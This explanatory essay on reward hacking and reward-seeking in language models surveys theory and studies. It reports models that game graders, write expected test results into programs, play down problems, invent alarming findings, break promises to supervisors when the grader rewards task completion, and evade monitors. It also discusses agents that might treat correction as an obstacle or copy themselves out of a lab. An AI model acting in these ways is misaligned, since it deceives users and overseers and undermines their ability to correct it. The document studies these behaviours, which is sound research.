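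Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of data to this picture. By their theory, the greatest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the divergence allowed. The square root of K matches the early rise that Gao and colleagues found. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation can't bring more true reward and may reduce it.

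They tested this using a judge with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they generated up to 8,192 answers to a question, chose the one with the highest proxy reward, and recorded the highest true reward this method reached at any number of answers. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in those peaks. It still fitted well when noise reversed a third of the judgements.

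The gain grows very slowly with more data. If it is proportional to √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, then starting from 600 comparisons, 500 times as much data raises the gain by only about 40 per cent, and doubling it would take about 130 billion comparisons. However, the judge was a model, and the researchers selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a new policy. They list tests with people and with policy training as future work.

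As a proxy reward is optimised, the true reward may rise and then fall, but it can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the behaviour that optimisation finds. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant, which is wrong everywhere but does no harm.

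A legal reasoning model in *Better Call Reward* (2026) seems to have got worse almost as soon as training began. The table shows its accuracy on 84 questions that weren't used for training, at three checkpoints from the first tenth of the run.

| Training step (of 476) | Proxy reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50% |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44% |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33% |

On a larger set of 320 questions, training lowered accuracy by 43 percentage points. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Its answers also became longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

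### Stopping early, staying close and allowing for doubt

Stopping early works if somebody knows when to stop. In the example of the lonely owner, the right moment is after five hours of cleaning, but no change in the proxy marks that point. Engineers therefore need an independent measure of what they want, such as the held-out legal questions. They also need to check it often, because the true reward can collapse suddenly after a long rise, as it did in experiments that Skalse and colleagues cite.

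An agent is usually kept close to a trusted policy by subtracting a penalty from its proxy reward when it diverges from that policy. Suppose the trusted policy puts dinner off on one cooking day in a hundred. Always putting dinner off then has a divergence of ln 100 ≈ 4.6 a day. With a penalty of 1 per unit of divergence, always putting dinner off earns 3.8 − 4.6 = −0.8 a day, while serving it promptly earns 1.99. The best policy under this penalty puts dinner off on about 6 per cent of cooking days, and the owner still gets 1.90 a day, which is almost the maximum.

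The penalty has to be large enough, however. At a third of that size, cooking forever earns 2.3 a day and beats prompt dinners again. The trusted policy also has to deserve the trust. If it puts dinner off half the time, the divergence is only 0.7 a day, and cooking forever earns 3.1 even with the full penalty. The legal model is another warning, since its logged divergence was still below 0.01 when its accuracy had fallen to 33 per cent. (That figure may be an average per word or part of a word, in which case it isn't comparable with K above.)

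The third remedy is to act cautiously where the reward is uncertain, as the plant-watering robot did by using the most pessimistic of several predictors. With only one clip in a thousand showing hidden dishes, several reward models would probably give different scores for hiding dishes in the cupboard, and the robot would wash them instead. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Banghua Zhu and colleagues showing that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, provided the data cover enough of the relevant behaviour.

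This kind of caution wouldn't protect the dinner parties, because every reward model would be based on the same wrong assumption about the owner's choices and would assign cooking a value of 95. More data would only bring the models' estimates closer together.

Designers can also keep correcting the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this leads to steady improvement if the robot changes the world slowly, doesn't waste resources, and is always rewarded for whatever people would currently gain most from. The elderly owner would first ask for cleaning, then stop the robot at five hours. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining a language model's reward on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round brings a smaller gain.

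### Is limited optimisation good enough?

Some of this evidence supports the view that an imperfect reward is fine as long as nobody optimises it too hard. In the experiments by Aouad and colleagues, even proxies trained on limited data could pick out better answers. Skalse and colleagues cite a study in which Alexander Pan and colleagues deliberately built faulty proxies and found reward hacking in only five of nine settings. Skalse and colleagues also wrote in 2022 that engineers had usually managed to avoid reward hacking in practice.

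*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) agrees that most known cases are benign and that designers can typically fix them. It even proves a version of the relaxed view, which it calls Goldilocks' Law. However tightly we limit the information a reward contains about people's wishes, some reward within that limit improves on the starting point when optimised to the right degree. The theorem needs only a mild condition, but it doesn't show that a particular company's reward is one of the good ones, or how hard to optimise it.

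The paper mainly argues that the relaxed view fails for very capable agents with a fixed reward on outcomes. It sets a lower limit on how much information about people's wishes a safe reward must contain. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, and the agent can bring about only one in a million, but nobody knows in advance which ones. The reward must then contain about 4 million bits for the agent to reach a safe outcome at least half the time. It needs this much information because most of the safe outcomes will turn out to be impossible, so it has to cover many of them.

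Four million bits is only half a megabyte, so the requirement would have to be much larger to be prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for a coding agent, describing a single outcome could take terabytes, and that a reward might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the limit depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long they take to describe. The proof also assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about the others. A second version allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. Neither assumption fits people's values, because someone who minds one kind of blackout will probably mind the other kinds for the same reasons. The theorem is therefore a reason for concern about powerful agents, but it can't be used to estimate the danger.

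Limiting optimisation also makes valuable discoveries less likely. An agent that stays close to what people already do is unlikely to find a cure for cancer that nobody has thought of, and such discoveries are the main reason to reward outcomes.

### How often models exploit their rewards

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. In the clearest comparison, between two related DeepSeek models, the rate of exploitation was 0.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9 per cent for R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning (*EvalSafetyGap*, 2026). This suggests that reinforcement learning made exploitation more common, though it is only one pair of models, and both are nearly two years old. *EvalSafetyGap* also warns against combining different kinds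 of reward hacking into a single rate.

In 72 per cent of the cases Thaman found, the model explicitly justified the shortcut in its written reasoning, often presenting it as a legitimate way to solve the problem. Some models that almost never took shortcuts on the standard tasks took them more often on harder versions. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found a similar pattern. Nearly every frontier coding model tried to obtain the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems. A reward that works well on tasks a model can do honestly may therefore fail on tasks it can't.

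## Does the reward have to represent human values for an agent to learn them?

AI companies train chatbots by scoring pieces of text rather than states of the world, and the scores cover only a small part of what people value. The chatbots are still mostly polite and helpful, probably in large part because they learned to imitate human writing before anyone rewarded them. So an agent may learn values that its reward doesn't express, and even a reward that expresses values perfectly may not be enough to teach them.

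### What AI companies reward

While a language model writes an answer, the state is the text so far, including the user's request. Each action adds a word or part of a word, and the reward usually comes at the end. This state contains the whole history of the conversation, so some of the limits on Markov rewards don't apply within it. For example, a promise the model made ten lines earlier is still in the text. But the text doesn't show what happens outside it, such as whether a user who followed medical advice got better. When a model operates a computer, the text includes what the computer prints, but not most of the files and settings.

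Companies commonly get the reward from one of these sources.

| Source of the reward | What it scores | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A preference model fitted to people's choices between answers | The request and the answer | Whether the answer is true, and what happens to people who rely on it |
| A language model that judges by a rubric or written principles | The text, as far as the principles apply to it | Anything the principles don't mention or the judge doesn't notice |
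| An automatic check, such as running tests on a program | Whether the result passes | How the model got the result, and everything the tests don't cover |

A company can also add different reward signals together. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score.

The way a judge model assesses answers can affect how easily an agent exploits the reward. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small language model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first scored each investigation separately, in two ways. The investigator learned to exploit both scores, by manufacturing alarming findings or by stating conclusions it hadn't established. A judge that compared two investigations of the same model was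 harder to exploit. They also had to include models without hidden bad behaviour, because otherwise the investigator raised too many false alarms.

None of these rewards is a theory of what people value. An engineer who rewards a model for passing tests doesn't think passing tests is a human value, but hopes the model will learn to write good programs and keep writing them where there are no tests.

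### Rewards from measurements of the world

In 2025 David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed rewards that reach beyond the text. In a chapter called "Welcome to the Era of Experience", they predict that future agents will learn mostly from their own experience instead of from human data. The world is full of measurements that could serve as rewards, such as exam results, profits, heart rates and energy consumption. A neural network would combine them to suit the user's goal. In a simple version,

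reward = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …,

where each m is a measurement and each weight w depends on what the user asked for. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user would also report how satisfied they are, and this feedback would adjust the weights. A small amount of human data could then steer a large amount of learning.

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepts the prediction about future agents but expects these rewards to make them dangerous. If the reward counts steps registered by a fitness tracker, the agent can strap the tracker to a paint shaker. If it counts hours of sleep, the agent can drug the user. An agent rewarded for the user's Spanish exam results can bribe the examiner, and one rewarded for the user's satisfaction can force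 the user to report being satisfied.

Silver said on a podcast that human feedback could deal with such cases. If an agent made so many paperclips that people became distressed, their distress would change the weights, and the agent would start pursuing something else. Silver didn't claim to have the answers and said that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

Byrnes expects Silver and Sutton to reply that their proposal has two levels. In Byrnes's rough sketch of it, the user presses a "good" or "bad" button, a small learning program uses the presses to set the weights on a hundred measurements, and the main agent maximises the weighted sum. Byrnes answers that a clever way of choosing the weights doesn't help if every setting gives a capable agent a dangerous goal.

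This answer is convincing only for an agent that can stop people from changing the weights. If a weaker agent wakes its user at four in the morning to go jogging, people will soon change its weights. Byrnes agrees that, for now, engineers can fix faults by watching the agent, switching it off and changing the reward. This stops working once the agent plans well enough to treat the correction as one more obstacle, as the agent in the grid of rocks and diamonds did when it avoided the user. Rewards that cover only the next hour would give the agent less reason to seize control, but they would also remove the long-term planning that makes such agents attractive.

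Even ordinary fixes have worked less well than Byrnes expected. In a comment on the essay, Byrnes called the dishonesty of OpenAI's model o3 a minor problem that companies would correct very soon without new ideas. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current AIs still routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test results into a program or playing down problems.

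### Rewards on behaviour and rewards on thoughts

Byrnes argues that better measurements wouldn't be enough. *Reward Function Design* (2025) calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's outward behaviour and the state of the world. Nearly every reward that researchers use is behaviorist. In a standard MDP, the state describes the agent's environment, so a reward over states can't depend on what the agent was thinking.

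The objection is that a penalty for stealing is usually a penalty for getting caught. Suppose a robot that runs a shop earns 1 each time it overcharges a customer and loses 10 if the customer notices. The robot can tell which customers check their receipts. Overcharging a customer who checks brings −9, and overcharging one who doesn't brings 1, so training teaches the robot to cheat customers who don't check. Byrnes expects a capable agent to generalise from such successes to the idea that breaking rules is fine as long as nobody finds out. Such an agent might then behave well for years while it looks for a chance to copy itself out of the laboratory.

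A reward over the full state could penalise every overcharge, noticed or not. But somebody would have to detect the overcharges to calculate that reward. The argument is therefore about rewards that people can compute, and it doesn't rule out the existence of a suitable reward.

*What Values May an AI Learn?* gives a similar example about honesty. It imagines a chatbot with a critic, a part that learns to predict the reward for an answer from the chatbot's internal activity. The reward itself still depends on how a person judges the finished answer. The critic could favour answers that match the chatbot's beliefs. But the chatbot also has to represent the user's beliefs, because it needs to predict the user's reaction. Favouring answers that match the user's beliefs is about as simple and predicts the reward better, since users approve of falsehoods they believe and sometimes punish true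 statements. So the critic learns to favour telling people what they already think.

Byrnes thinks people are different because the human brain partly bases its rewards on thoughts. Suppose you could press a button that would vaporise a planet of billions of happy aliens and get your spouse a bubble tea, and nobody would ever know. Byrnes would refuse, as most people presumably would. His explanation is that people feel bad as soon as they imagine how they would look to someone they admire. A simpler example is a spider in the room. Believing it is there is unpleasant even when you can't see it, so closing your eyes doesn't solve the problem.

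Hibbard defines the reward over the agent's model of the world, which has the same advantage for spiders and for dogs in another room. In Byrnes's idea, the agent's thoughts about itself and its plans can also affect the reward.

Nobody knows how to build such a reward. Byrnes is studying how the brain does it and doesn't have an answer yet. A program that reads an agent's thoughts may also make mistakes that the agent learns to exploit. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) notes that penalising the cheating a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. An agent could likewise learn to think about overcharging in terms that a thought-reading program doesn't recognise.

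### Reward as a cause of motives

Agents don't always come to want whatever brings reward, though much of this debate supposes they do. As a counterexample, Byrnes points out that many people avoid addictive drugs they have never tried, although the drugs would be highly rewarding. Some alcoholics take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, in effect changing their own reward function to match their other values.

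Alexander Turner treats this as the normal case in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). The essay is mainly about simple learning methods called policy gradients. After an action, these methods change the agent's parameters, θ, by

Δθ = α × G × ∇ log π(a | s).

The last factor is the direction that makes action *a* more likely in state *s*, *G* is the return, and *α* is the step size. The return only determines how strongly the update reinforces the agent's recent behaviour. The rule doesn't give the agent a desire for high returns, or even a concept of return.

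Suppose someone presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens whatever in the robot led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and steering towards the bin. Later the robot learns what the button does and could press the button itself. But if it cares about clearing up rubbish, it has a reason not to, because the reward would train it to press buttons and leave rubbish lying around.

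Training does select agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. If the goal is always the only red object in sight, training also selects agents that head for red objects. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but people still use contraception, so selection for a result doesn't guarantee that agents will pursue it.

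Another objection is that some learning methods provably end up with the policy that maximises reward. These proofs assume that the agent explores enough to find every source of reward, but real agents don't try everything. Turner points out that, by the same reasoning, someone who learned in this way would be bound to cross the world to take cocaine.

We can apply this to the robot that broke a cup and has only a camera pointed at the floor. No reward based on its images makes taking the pieces to the bin the single best option, because hiding them behind the sofa is quicker. But suppose the robot starts out taking the pieces to the bin 60 per cent of the time, hiding them 20 per cent and leaving them where they are 20 per cent. These options earn rewards of 0.9, 1 and 0, for an average of 0.74. The basic policy-gradient rule raises the robot's tendency towards each option by how often the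 robot chooses it, multiplied by how far its reward is above the average.

| Option | Reward | Initial push |
|---|---|---|
| Bin | 0.9 | 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.74) = 0.096 |
| Sofa | 1 | 0.2 × (1 − 0.74) = 0.052 |
| Leave the pieces | 0 | 0.2 × (0 − 0.74) = −0.148 |

Training reinforces the bin more than the sofa, even though the bin earns less reward, because the robot already uses the bin more often. A robot that never tried the sofa would learn nothing about it. So a reward that ranks the options wrongly can still train a robot that does what its owner wants.

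This makes the agent's starting habits very important. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this kind of effect "rich-get-richer dynamics", and *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that the reward can evaluate only the motives an agent tries out. But the advantage of a starting habit may not last. Once the robot has almost stopped leaving the pieces on the floor, its average reward lies between 0.9 and 1. The reward for using the bin is then below average and the reward for using the sofa is above it, so if the robot still tries the sofa now and then, enough further training makes the sofa its most frequent choice.

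Hu, Turner and colleagues tested another way to separate what an agent learns from what earns reward. When a monitor detects cheating during training, their method confines the resulting changes to a designated set of parameters, which the researchers delete afterwards. In experiments with small models and simple monitors, the models learned the intended task without the cheating, and the method could even prevent kinds of cheating that the monitors couldn't detect. What a model learns therefore depends on which parameters training changes, as well as on the reward.

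### When a model follows its grader

Turner describes one way an agent could come to want reward. If you eat pizza while thinking "this is going to be so rewarding", the reward strengthens that thought along with your other thoughts. A robot that knows nothing about reward functions can't have such thoughts, but language models learn about graders from the text they train on. Turner wrote in 2022 that the essay hadn't yet analysed the effects of reinforcement learning on a pretrained language model.

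*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) later tested this on versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved during capabilities training, which included no safety training. The paper defines reward-seeking as how much a model's beliefs about its grader change its behaviour. This is hard to measure by watching the model, because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that follows its developers' intent whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend.

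The researchers therefore changed what the models believed. They had a language model write thousands of false documents, such as news articles and training manuals, and trained copies of each version on them. One copy learned, for example, that the grader prefers a compact way of building lists in Python while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. If f is the compact style, then

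grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f and users don't) − (rate of f when users prefer f and the grader doesn't).

A model that uses the compact style 70 per cent of the time in the first case and 30 per cent in the second has a gap of 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that sides with users has a negative gap. The grader and users must have opposing preferences, because when the documents in early experiments described only one party's preference, models inferred that the others would want the same thing.

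Højmark and colleagues tested models on three harmless choices of coding style, where the grader's preference conflicted with that of users or OpenAI's leadership, or with an invented EU law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models tended to favour the grader over the other parties more as training went on. Their preferences among the other parties changed comparatively little, so they weren't just becoming more obedient to everyone.

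They also tested a choice between honesty and success. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't complete its task without it. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task completed. The table shows how often the model broke its promise. Each figure is based on about 300 attempts.

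| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Turner's essay calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. The late version comes close to this. When it believed that the grader wanted honesty and the leadership wanted the task done, it left the task undone 91 per cent of the time. It broke nearly all its promises when it believed the grader preferred that, so respect for promises doesn't explain the result.

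There is good evidence that the method measures what it should. The researchers trained three versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version was trained to please. Højmark and colleagues report in their summary of the study that training gpt-oss-120b to cheat for reward raised its average grader gap from 33 to 86 points. The gap changed far less in a second model, which seemed to have learned cheating less thoroughly.

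The strength of the trend varied between coding tests, and the documents may have favoured the grader in some way the researchers didn't notice. The study also can't show whether a model values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to itself. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that a wish for high reward on the current task is only one of several similar motives, which carry different risks.

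The effect may not be general either. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, failed to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. This was one person's course project, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking. The amount and variety of training may make the difference.

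### Why some traits spread

In December 2026 Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research proposed a way to study this mathematically. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers checked it against several training set-ups and models. *Physics of RL* (2026) uses a toy model to study when training favours reward-seeking. In that model, reward-seeking can start out rarer and still prevail if the training is varied enough.

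A simplified calculation shows why variety in the training tasks might matter. Suppose training has 20 rounds, and each round doubles the strength of every strategy that earned the reward. Each habit earns the reward on only one kind of task. Reward-seeking (working out what the grader wants) earns it on every kind but starts a thousandth as strong as each habit.

| Kinds of task | Rounds for each kind | Growth of each habit | Growth of reward-seeking | Final strength of reward-seeking, relative to a habit |
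|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2²⁰ | 2²⁰ | 0.001 |
| 2 | 10 | 2¹⁰ | 2²⁰ | 1.02 |
| 20 | 1 | 2 | 2²⁰ | 524 |

Turner anticipated this in 2022. When an agent trains on a broad range of tasks, all of them could reinforce thoughts about reward, while each specialized skill is reinforced only by its own tasks. But Turner added that such training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do what earns the reward as for agents that seek it. Trying to do what the user wants also works on every kind of task, so by this calculation it would grow as fast as reward-seeking, as long as the grader scored everything correctly.

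Mistakes by the grader upset this balance. When the grader approves of something the user wouldn't want, only reward-seeking earns the reward, so it doubles in strength relative to good intentions. If it starts a thousandth as strong, it is equally strong after ten such rounds. So the reward doesn't have to express everything people value, but how often its mistakes come up in training matters a great deal. A model that learned from human writing may start with a strong tendency to help, which gives the trainers more room for error.

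OpenAI researchers used reinforcement learning to reward a model for traits such as truthfulness and accepting correction in realistic situations, and it improved on many other tests of alignment. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results with a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b. The trained model also behaved better on subjects outside its training, and prompting it to play a bad character was less effective at undoing this. Two other models improved much less, perhaps because the training data weren't good enough for them or they had less room to improve.

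These results suggest that a reward covering a few situations can teach a model values that apply more widely. However, a reward-seeking model would also do well on alignment tests if it realised they were graded. False documents about the grader could help distinguish a reward-seeking model from one that had come to value honesty, because the honest model should stay honest even after coming to believe that its grader prefers something else.
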